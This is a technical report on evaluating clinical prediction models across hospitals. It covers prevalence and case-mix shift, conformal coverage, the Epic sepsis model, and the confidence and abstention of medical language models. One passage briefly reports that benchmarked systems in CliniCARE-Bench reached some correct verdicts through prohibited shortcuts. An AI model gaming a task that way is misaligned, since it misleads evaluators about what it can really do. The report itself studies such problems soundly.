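When only the case mix changes, a hospital sees a different mix of patients, but patients with the same findings still have the same risk. For example, a diabetes clinic sees more people with diabetes than a general practice does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk of a heart attack in both places. When only the prevalence changes, a disease is more or less common, but the findings in patients with the disease stay the same, as do the findings in patients without it. For example, a stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital does, but a stroke may look the same on scans at both. The relation between findings and outcome changes when the same findings carry a different risk, perhaps because of a new treatment, a different scanner or a different definition of the disease.

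van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, shows that calibration can survive a change in case mix, because it depends on the risk of patients with given findings. AUROC usually changes. After a change in prevalence, AUROC stays the same and calibration fails. If the relation between findings and outcome changes, neither is safe. The paper expects models of future outcomes to face mostly changes in case mix, and diagnostic models to face mostly changes in prevalence.

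Data from 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models partly support this. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration. The theory also implies that unchanged AUROC and calibration at a second hospital are less reassuring than they seem, because the two hospitals probably have similar patients.

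Calibration is guaranteed to hold when the case mix changes only if it is strong, meaning that the predicted risk is correct for every combination of findings. In the earlier example, the model predicted a 30% risk for all 200 patients, but the true risk was 46% for 120 of them and 6% for the other 80. If another hospital has 40 of the high-risk patients and 160 of the low-risk patients, only 14% of them will have the disease. The risk within each group is unchanged, but the model still predicts 30%, about twice the observed frequency.

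### Moving from 20% prevalence to 5%

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients at one hospital have a disease. A finding appears in 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so 80 patients in each group have the finding. A model that predicts a 50% risk for these 160 patients is correct.

At a second hospital, only 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease. If the finding is as common within each group as before, it appears in 20 patients with the disease and 95 without it. The correct risk is now 20/115, or 17%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives the general adjustment, which in terms of odds is

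new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the old prevalence and π₁ the new one. Here the old odds are 1, and the new odds are (1/19)/(1/4) = 0.21, which is again a probability of 17%. If clinicians act above a threshold of 25%, they should treat patients with this finding at the first hospital but not at the second. Software that still showed 50% would lead them to treat these patients at both.

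Some guarantees still hold after this kind of change. The finding still appears in 40% of patients with the disease, so a bound on the share of missed cases remains valid. Set coverage for each diagnosis also remains valid if the developer chose a separate threshold for each. Bounds on the overall error rate or on predictive values are no longer guaranteed to hold. Among patients without the finding, 14% have the disease at the first hospital and 3% at the second. Moving a system that clears patients is therefore riskier in the other direction, to a hospital where the disease is more common.

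### A kidney-disease model on data from another country

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. The study then applied them to 97 patients from a small public sample of MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in the Boston data. The target for set coverage was 90%.

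| Model | Set coverage, India | Set coverage, Boston | Boston patients given a single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 100% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 80% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 47% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 94% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 99% |

A set with one diagnosis looks like a confident answer, so four of the models would have seemed confident in Boston while being wrong about most patients. Logistic regression gave each patient a single label and apparently labelled almost all of them as having kidney disease. Its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of patients who had the disease, and its ECE of 0.76 is about what a model would get by predicting a risk near 100% for everyone.

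XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, returned an empty set for 53% of the Boston patients. A hospital could treat these empty sets as a warning. The study's deployment checklist instead required a single label for at least 70% of patients, and XGBoost scored lowest of the five models.

The study attributes the failure mainly to prevalence, along with missing data and an Indian dataset that was too easy. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and the study filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. Prevalence can't be the whole explanation, because a change in prevalence alone would have left AUROC at 1.00, but it fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. This near-random ranking is surprising because the Boston labels came from a formula based on creatinine, which was also an input to the models. A data mismatch, such as laboratory values in different units, may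 have contributed.

The samples are small, with 60 patients in the calibration set, 61 in the Indian test and 23 with kidney disease in Boston. Chance still can't explain the fall in coverage from 97% to 21%, since even with 97 patients the 95% interval for the lower figure is about 13% to 30%. But the Boston sample is meant for software practice, and the study calls the exercise a stress test. The result shows that a conformal guarantee can fail almost completely while the outputs still look confident, but not how far coverage would fall for a carefully developed model with complete data. The study also calls a drop in coverage an "immediate signal", but a hospital can measure coverage only after it learns the true diagnoses.

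### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In a later test at the University of Michigan, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the university's research institute IHPI, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes. The researchers used a different definition, so the outcome being predicted differed between the two evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in external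 tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on infection and organ dysfunction. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

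| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But the threshold varied widely, and if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. A difference in prevalence alone can't explain this, because it would not change AUROC or the share of cases caught at a given score. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. Each site had also tuned the model on its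 own patients, so the four scores came from slightly different models.

The evaluation also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score. If a hospital counts them as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to between 48% and 54% elsewhere. The main results table has no measure of calibration, but the supplement contains a calibration plot for each site. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

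### Averages that hide differences between hospitals

Combined results from many hospitals can obscure failures at some of them. If set coverage is 96% at one hospital and 84% at another of the same size, the combined coverage is 90%.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found this kind of cancellation in predictions of death for intensive-care patients from 82 US hospitals. They set separate conformal thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as a laboratory test. With logistic regression, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage errors by 1.9 percentage points when they pooled patients from all the test hospitals. When they calculated the error within each hospital and then averaged the results, the improvement was only about 0.45 points.

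A more serious problem appeared with their XGBoost model. Overall set coverage was 89.5%, but the sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the overall figure hid these errors. Using a separate threshold for each combination of outcome and predicted risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both death and survival. You et al. recommend that multi-site studies report coverage for each outcome, the contents of the sets, and how they combined the hospitals' results.

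### Remedies and their assumptions

Local recalibration requires the fewest assumptions about what has changed. With enough labelled cases, it can repair calibration after any of the three kinds of change, as long as future patients resemble the local sample. It can't restore a model's lost ability to rank patients, so it would not have fixed the kidney-disease models.

Prevalence adjustment needs only probabilities that were correct at the old prevalence and the value of the new one. It assumes that findings within each outcome group stay the same. This assumption often fails. For example, patients at a specialist centre may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. Van Amsterdam cites reviews in which the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests vary with prevalence.

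Even a correct adjustment can reduce how often a system answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a selective system on requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the total, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

*Weighted conformal prediction*

Weighted conformal prediction addresses changes in case mix by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new hospital's patients. Suppose a calibration set has 160 younger and 40 older patients, and half of the new hospital's patients are older. Each older patient gets a weight of 2.5 (50% divided by 20%), and each younger one a weight of 0.625 (50% divided by 80%). The conformal threshold is then a weighted quantile of the calibration scores, with the new patient's weight included.

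In Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, the example is aircraft-wing noise with an artificial shift. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, against a target of 90%, while the weighted version covered 90.8%. But the weighting uses the data less efficiently. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

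In the hospital example this is 200²/312.5 = 128, so the 200 calibration cases are worth about 128.

The method requires that patients with the same findings have the same risk at both hospitals, and that the calibration set includes every kind of patient the new hospital sees, because weighting cannot make up for a group with no calibration cases. The weights must also be right. Tibshirani and colleagues knew the true weights in their example, but a hospital would have to estimate them from many unlabelled records, which is hard when each record has hundreds of variables. Making no correction can be worse, though. In *KMM-CP* (2026), a study of molecular data, the average gap between actual and target coverage rose from 0.4 to 18 percentage points on one dataset when the molecules changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes similar weights for changes in prevalence.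 PyHealth's *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation for a healthcare software library, includes a ready-made version for case mix, so the main difficulty for a hospital is checking the assumptions.

*Averaging over plausible prevalences*

A developer may not know the prevalence of a disease at every hospital that will use a model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes that experts set a lower and an upper limit on prevalence, and that net benefit be averaged over that range after adjusting the predictions for each prevalence. The average is uniform on the log-odds scale, so for a disease that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 people, about half the weight goes to prevalences below 1 in 1,000.

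This is a sensible way to choose between models for many hospitals, because it rewards calibration at the probabilities that matter for decisions. It doesn't guarantee good performance at any one hospital, since a good average can include poor results at one end of the range. It also relies on the same assumption as prevalence adjustment. The paper fixes the relative harm of the two mistakes, and acknowledges that averaging over uncertain harms as well produces formulas that are hard to interpret.

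*Certificates for a limited amount of shift*

Another approach is to set a limit on how much the new patients may differ and prepare for the worst case within it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general form, in which the error rate in the new population is at most the old error rate plus an allowance for the size of the shift. Someone has to choose that size or estimate it from data.

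Extending the guarantee to another hospital takes more test cases. For example, suppose each kind of stroke patient's share of all stroke patients is at most three times as large at the new hospital as at the old one, and the model is equally likely to miss a given kind of stroke at both. The miss rate at the new hospital is then at most three times the rate at the old one. To guarantee a miss rate below 1% at the new hospital, the developer must show a rate below 0.33% at the old one, which takes 898 stroke cases without a miss instead of 299.

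Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a minimum answer rate, so that a system can't obtain a certificate by referring almost everyone. Their method uses labelled cases from the original population and unlabelled cases from the new one. It either certifies, with a stated confidence, that the system meets both the error limit and the minimum answer rate, or refuses. Let s be the gap between the highest answer rate at which the error limit can hold and the minimum rate β that the operator wants. The smallest gap the method can certify is roughly

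s ≈ (1/κ)√(β/n) + √(β/m)

where n is the number of labelled cases, m is the number of unlabelled cases, and κ measures how far the error rate of the last cases answered exceeds the limit. Certifying a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases of both kinds.

The formula applies when developers know how much more or less common each kind of case is in the new population. Liu and colleagues prove that if developers know only an upper limit on these ratios, no valid method can reliably certify every system that meets both requirements, however much data is available. Their practical version therefore assumes that developers can divide cases in advance into groups within which the ratio is constant. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued 583 certificates with known ratios but only 8 with estimated ones, and none was false. In a test that moved a question-answering system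 from one collection of texts to another, the method issued no certificate. The certificates are therefore valid under their assumptions but, so far, rarely available in the conditions a hospital would face.

### Why no guarantee covers every shift

Suppose two hospitals have patient records that look alike, and nobody has yet checked who developed sepsis. At the first, 1% of the patients whom a model clears have sepsis, as in the original test. At the second, a new infection causes sepsis without the usual early signs, so 10% of the cleared patients have it. Any method that uses only the records and the original test must give the same result for both hospitals. A guarantee that the error rate is at most 2% would be false at the second hospital, but withholding it would leave the first without a guarantee that is true there. The only outputs that are safe under every possible shift are useless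 ones, such as referring everyone or listing every diagnosis.

More unlabelled records don't help when the relation between inputs and outcome changes but the inputs don't. *Available Guardrails* reports that in this case reweighting had no change in the inputs to correct for. Recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% after a 5% shift, but only by roughly halving the answer rate. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system answered nothing.

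*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects theorems about models that learn from one population and predict in another. Even if patients with the same findings have the same risk and the two populations are close by a standard measure of distance, the model's error rate in the second population can exceed 50% with high probability. A hospital therefore can't infer that a model will work there just because its patients resemble those the model learned from.

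### Deliberate manipulation

The changes described so far are not attempts to mislead the model. The new hospital can measure their effect on a sample of its patients, because future patients will mostly resemble the sample. The sample may not reveal the effect of deliberate manipulation, because the person changing the input can look for cases on which the model fails. Someone might alter a few pixels in a scan, or add a diagnosis code to a record to obtain approval for a treatment. A model that errs on 1% of ordinary scans could err on every scan that person submits.

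A guarantee based on a random sample therefore doesn't cover manipulation. Some security methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer for a given input. That proof doesn't cover a new scanner, which may change every image by more than the permitted amount. Evaluators need separate tests for manipulation and new equipment, and a developer who calls a model "robust" should state which one the tests covered.

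### A protocol for a new site

A hospital can test a model without affecting care by running it in the background and hiding the results from clinicians. The steps below assume that developers have already fixed the model, the decision threshold and the error limits.

1. List what differs from the original test, including prevalence, referral routes, scanners, missing measurements and treatment. Use the same definition of the outcome at every site, and check that it matches what clinicians want to predict.
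2. Include consecutive patients, even those with missing data. Count patients without a usable score separately, and include them when calculating the share of cases missed.
3. Compare the inputs and outputs with those from the original test before collecting outcomes. Wrong units, a jump in predicted risk or many empty sets may appear within days. In the kidney-disease study, this check would probably have revealed that one model was labelling almost everybody as ill.
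4. Collect outcomes and report each hospital separately. The results should include the calibration curve, AUROC, the answer rate, errors on answered cases and set coverage for each diagnosis.
5. Compare scanners within the same hospital where possible, because a difference between hospitals may come from the patients. Test the subgroups named in the specification, and make no claim about those with too few cases.
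6. Use the pattern of results to choose a repair. Stable AUROC with risks that are all too high or too low suggests a change in prevalence. If both AUROC and calibration get worse, look for data errors and changes in the outcome before recalibrating. Test any repaired model on new patients.

To claim with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of strokes at each of four hospitals, a developer using the Bonferroni correction must test it on 437 stroke cases at each hospital without a miss. Few hospitals could collect that many cases in a short trial, so they may only be able to support a limit above 1%.

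If the model passes, the developer can say that this version, at this threshold, met the stated limits with the stated confidence for patients like those tested at these four hospitals. That claim doesn't cover a fifth hospital. Even if the four were a random sample of all hospitals and the model passed at every one, the exact binomial bound would show only that it would fail at fewer than 53% of hospitals. Showing a failure rate below 10% would require passes at 29 out of 29 randomly chosen hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer for such studies are seldom a random sample, so a hospital that wants the guarantee for its own patients has to run the test itself.

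## Evaluating the confidence of medical language models

The classifiers in earlier sections assign a probability to each outcome on a fixed list, but a language model writes text. When asked about chest pain, it may suggest two diagnoses, recommend a blood test and warn against a drug. Some of these statements may be right and others wrong, and no single probability comes with the answer. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have the same problem. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a correct answer and find a confidence score to compare with whether the answer is correct.

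### Judging free text

Exact matching is too strict for grading answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) gives the example of a question about an X-ray whose reference answer is "heart". Exact matching would reject "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged". Many researchers instead use a second language model as a judge, but these judges make mistakes too. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test of advice on a cancer of the upper throat, the judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians on 81.4% of 548 labels in one audit but only 70.5% of 1,013 in another. Answers often combined sound advice with unsafe recommendations, so a single overall grade could hide the dangerous part.

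Automatic scores can also disagree with doctors' judgements. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, asked radiologists to judge 970 reports that a model had written for 97 chest X-ray studies. A report was acceptable if its clinically relevant findings were correct, and 39.4% passed. Earlier conformal methods had decided which reports were acceptable using CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from a report and compares them with those in the original radiologist's report. CheXbert's scores showed no positive association with the new judgements (rank correlation −0.13, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). The best of the 14 automatic measures, which counts clinically significant errors, had a correlation of 0.70. The original reports were part of the problem, since the radiologists also rejected 30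 of those 97.

The judge's errors affect any guarantee based on its decisions. Suppose a system is wrong in 8% of the answers it gives without review, and the judge marks only 60% of those answers as wrong. The measured error rate is then 4.8%, so with enough cases the system would pass a 5% limit. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it marked the answer as correct.

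### Where a confidence score comes from

*Token probabilities*

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. This makes long answers look less likely than short ones, so evaluators often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The resulting score can rank answers, but it isn't the probability that an answer is correct.

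This score needs no extra computation, but it measures confidence in the wording rather than the diagnosis. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering "heart attack", 20% of "myocardial infarction", 30% of "pulmonary embolism" and 10% of "panic attack". The first two mean the same thing, so the model gives that diagnosis a probability of 60%, although no single wording exceeds 40%. Some commercial services also don't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate the score. *SIRF* (2026), a study of content moderation, left Claude out of a comparison for this reason.

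*Stated confidence*

A developer can ask the model how sure it is, which works with any model and takes only a few extra words. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) uses a prompt that requests two ratings from 0 to 10, one for what the model saw in a medical image and one for its reasoning. But the model generates these ratings as text, like the rest of its answer, so answers rated 9 won't necessarily be right 90% of the time. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to "true", which requires access to token probabilities.

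*Agreement and semantic entropy*

Another approach is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and count how many answers agree. This takes about ten times as much computation, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time.

Semantic entropy refines the count by grouping answers by meaning before calculating entropy. If ten answers to the chest-pain question followed the probabilities above, entropy would be 1.28 across the four wordings but 0.90 across the three diagnoses. Another model usually does this grouping. If it grouped strokes caused by a clot with strokes caused by bleeding, the score would not reflect a disagreement that changes treatment.

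*A trained estimator*

A small second model, often called a probe, can learn to predict from the language model's internal activity whether an answer is right. It takes little compute to run, but training it requires labelled answers and access to the language model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. It may also learn only which types of question the language model usually gets right.

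### How many answers could go without review

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine of these scores for deciding which answers a hospital could accept without review. They used five general-purpose models that anyone can download and three medical image question sets: SLAKE (2,094 questions on CT, MRI and X-ray images), PATH-VQA (6,111 on pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties). Two scores came from token probabilities, three from questioning the model again, and four from probes trained on everyday photographs. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. Its labels matched a non-expert annotator's on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers, but no clinician checked them.

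For each score, the researchers used learn-then-test on half of the questions to find a threshold that, with 95% confidence, kept the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, then measured the answer rate on the other half. With a 20% limit and one threshold for all five models, the best score accepted only 11.5% of SLAKE answers, and no score yielded a threshold with this guarantee on PATH-VQA. Setting a separate threshold for each model gave better results.

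A model's accuracy puts a ceiling on its answer rate. If a model is right on a share *a* of all questions, and at most a share τ of the accepted answers may be wrong, then

answer rate ≤ a / (1 − τ)

because the correct answers among those accepted can't outnumber all the correct answers. The table compares this ceiling with the SLAKE results at the 20% limit. The last column gives averages for a probe, BICR, that the researchers retrained on half of 1,000 labelled questions, using the other half to set the threshold.

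| Model | Accuracy | Ceiling on answer rate | Best certified rate without retraining | Certified rate with retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 90% | 47.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 86% | 54.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 81% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 65% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 59% | 0% | 0% |

A model's accuracy limits the share of questions it can answer without review, and how close it gets to that limit depends on how well its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The least accurate models could answer little or nothing without review, and a better confidence score can't make up for that. But every model fell short of its limit. LLaVA's was 59%, yet it could answer nothing without review. Qwen, which was 46.8% accurate on PATH-VQA, certified 28.9% of its answers there after retraining.

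An error rate of 20% would be too high for most clinical uses. At a 10% limit, the best single model could answer 26.9% of SLAKE questions. At 5%, no model could be certified with any score. The models made too many mistakes even when they were most confident, which probably mattered more than a shortage of labels. An exact binomial bound, corrected for the 100 thresholds the study tried, would certify a 5% limit after 149 accepted answers without an error, and the study's own bound needs only slightly more. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar problem on general-knowledge questions, where some models couldn't be certified at 5% with some sets of calibration data.

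Good calibration didn't predict a high answer rate. The probe with the lowest ECE on SLAKE (3.1%) certified 7.6% of answers across the five models, while the token-probability scores certified 11.5%. ECE averages over all answers, whereas the certificate depends on errors among the most confident answers.

Setting thresholds with the bound made high error rates much rarer. When the researchers chose thresholds that merely looked good enough on the labelled questions, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. Retraining the probe isn't always the best use of labels. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, 48.7% of Qwen's answers were certified when all the labels went to setting the threshold, but 5.1% when half went to retraining.

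### Confidence in answers that ignore the image

A vision-language model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each image with a blank one, the models lost 60.9% of their correct answers, so they had used the images for most of them. The researchers then gave the models 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions with unrelated photographs in place of the medical images. Answers that stayed the same whatever the picture were less accurate with the real image than other answers, and a calibrated confidence score would have been 1.71 percentage points lower for them. P(True) was 1.36 points lower. None of the trained probes gave the unchanged answers significantly lower scores, even after retraining, and two gave them scores about 2 points higher.

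A gap of 1.71 points is too small to affect overall calibration much. It matters more that the score didn't show which answers the model had given without relying on the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found larger differences. Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the researchers masked the target area of the X-ray, and 93.5% for correct answers that didn't change. A high confidence threshold would therefore favour answers that didn't depend on that area. Some of those answers may have been to easier questions, and the study compared the averages without a statistical test.

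Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how much a probe could learn from the questions alone by training a classifier without the images or answers. It predicted which SLAKE answers would be right better than the original BICR probe did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.70. But it certified only 13.3% of answers, compared with 37.6% for the retrained probe across the five models, so the retrained probe had learned more than which questions were easy. A developer who reports a better confidence score should include the same comparison, because AUROC alone would have made the text-only classifier look like a good safeguard.

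### Recent models on clinical tasks

Research from 2025, cited in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), found that language models gave right and wrong medical answers with almost the same confidence. Newer models are better calibrated on general questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error was about 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared with 20% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

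The clinical results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4o-mini on 78 cases. The models diagnosed each case from the patient's own photographs and rated their confidence from one to five. Their ratings were too high and almost unrelated to the case's difficulty. However, these were cheaper models, and the cases were harder than average. The correct diagnoses were also uncertain, since a dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the consensus of two colleagues only 28.6% of the time, about as often as Gemini's did (29.1%).

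*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It gave 17 models multiple-choice questions based on difficult real cases from a medical journal, and the only choices were three wrong diagnoses and an option to decline. GPT-5.2 chose to decline about half the time when that option was worded "None of the above". When it was worded "I don't know", the model chose it 25% of the time, no more often than random guessing would. When it was worded "I need assistance", the model chose it 20% of the time and gave a wrong diagnosis in the other 80% of cases.

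Guo and colleagues also report that the gap between accuracy and correct abstention widens as models get larger. The gap can widen just because accuracy improves faster than correct abstention, so a wider gap doesn't mean larger models abstain less. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" more often than the older GPT-4o, which did so 30% of the time.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to clinical work. It tested 16 systems, including frontier models that could search records and run calculations, on 750 cases from the Boston hospital database. One task was to find out whether a patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system could answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous, for example because the patient was on long-term dialysis.

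The systems chose the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Every system gave definite answers to unresolvable cases more often than it declined to answer resolvable ones. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers stopped counting correct verdicts that systems reached through prohibited shortcuts. The paper calls this a test of "calibrated abstention", but the systems chose verdicts without giving probabilities, so the results don't measure calibration as this report defines it.

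Its reference verdicts came mostly from a majority vote of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the full marking criteria. Clinicians agreed with 64 of 70 sampled verdicts, but they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, which may have raised agreement. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them, so part of the systems' measured error may reflect real disagreement about the answer.

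Even appropriate abstention may not protect patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

### Guarantees for generated text

The methods that limit errors in predictions can also limit errors in text, once developers choose which kind of error to count. One method, conformal factuality, aims to remove false statements. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes it as splitting an answer into claims, giving each a risk score, and keeping only the claims that score below a threshold.

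Suppose a developer has 99 labelled answers and wants at most 10% of future answers to contain a false claim after filtering. For each labelled answer, the developer finds the false claim with the lowest risk score. A threshold at or below that score removes every false claim from the answer. The developer uses the tenth lowest of these scores as the threshold. By the same rank argument as for prediction sets, a new answer has at most a 10/100 chance of keeping a false claim. This limit, too, holds on average over calibration sets.

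The guarantee depends on how "false" is defined. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and accepts only supported ones. However, a claim can be supported by an outdated retrieved document.

Whether the limit applies to claims or to whole answers also matters. If 5% of claims are false and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 40% of answers contain at least one false claim. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* limits the expected share of wrong items among the facts a model extracts from clinical notes, and tests this method on 10,000 visits to 898 practices. Such a limit suits a research database, where a few errors may do little harm, but a patient who reads one answer needs a limit on the chance that it contains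 any dangerous error. A limit on the share of false claims is also harder to guarantee because that share doesn't always fall when the filter becomes stricter, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes for medical questions.

An empty answer contains no false claims, and a filter can make advice worse by removing a true warning. If it keeps "ibuprofen reduces fever" but deletes "avoid ibuprofen with kidney disease", the remaining text is true but could harm someone. *CARE* (2026), a method for medical summaries, therefore sets separate limits on the probability that a summary contains an unsupported sentence without a warning flag and on the average share of important omissions that the system fails to bring to a reviewer's attention. Only the limit on omissions comes with a stated confidence for the particular calibration set. Neither limit applies to individual documents or to subgroups.

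Conformal methods can instead produce several versions of a text and guarantee that at least one is acceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tried this with ten X-ray reports per patient, aiming to include an acceptable report for 70% of patients. When the threshold was based on radiologists' judgements, the more reliable of two methods kept 8.6 of the ten reports on average, so a radiologist would have had to read nearly all of them to find an acceptable one. When it was based on CheXbert's labels, the sets shrank to about five reports, and 67% to 68% of patients had at least one report that radiologists accepted. That shortfall could be due to chance in a sample of 97, but the method did not guarantee that it would be small, because CheXbert's scores were unrelated to the radiologists' judgements.

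### Follow-up questions, new wording and new versions

Because each question in a conversation depends on the previous answers, one hundred conversations with ten questions each don't provide 1,000 independent cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake, treating five models' answers to the same questions as independent. This raised one probe's certified answer rate on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the resulting threshold broke the 20% limit on the test questions.

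In a consultation, a model also has to decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. *DoC* (2026) studies systems that must commit to a diagnosis early in a conversation and stay correct as more information arrives. If a system commits as soon as its confidence passes 90%, each new message gives it another chance to cross that threshold by luck. A threshold that worked for single questions may therefore allow more errors in conversations. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the complete rule for committing to a diagnosis on whole conversations and counting each conversation as one case. Recorded conversations are only a partial test, since patients might have replied differently to this model's questions.

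Small changes in wording can also change a model's output. *Same Facts, Different Diagnosis* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) rewrote 1,000 exam cases in different styles of speech without changing the clinical facts, and the models' diagnoses changed. A developer's instructions can have a similar effect, as the three ways of declining in *CLEAR* show. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that most models became more uncertain when the prompt explicitly allowed abstaining, but GPT-4.1 didn't always do so. A certificate therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt, confidence score and threshold, and tests need to include the ways real patients and staff write.

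A hospital that uses a model over the internet may not control when the provider updates it. An update can make the model more accurate and still invalidate the hospital's confidence threshold, because the same confidence score may now correspond to a different error rate. The hospital can rerun its labelled cases on the new version, provided nobody used those cases to develop or choose that version. If the model answers in free text, this means judging the new answers.

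### What multiple-choice tests are worth

Good calibration on medical exam questions may not carry over to patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, one of which is always right. A patient may leave out the decisive symptom, and the correct diagnosis may be one the model hasn't considered. *CLEAR* shows that a model can do badly when the correct option is removed. A model's confidence in a diagnosis also doesn't measure whether the advice that follows is safe.

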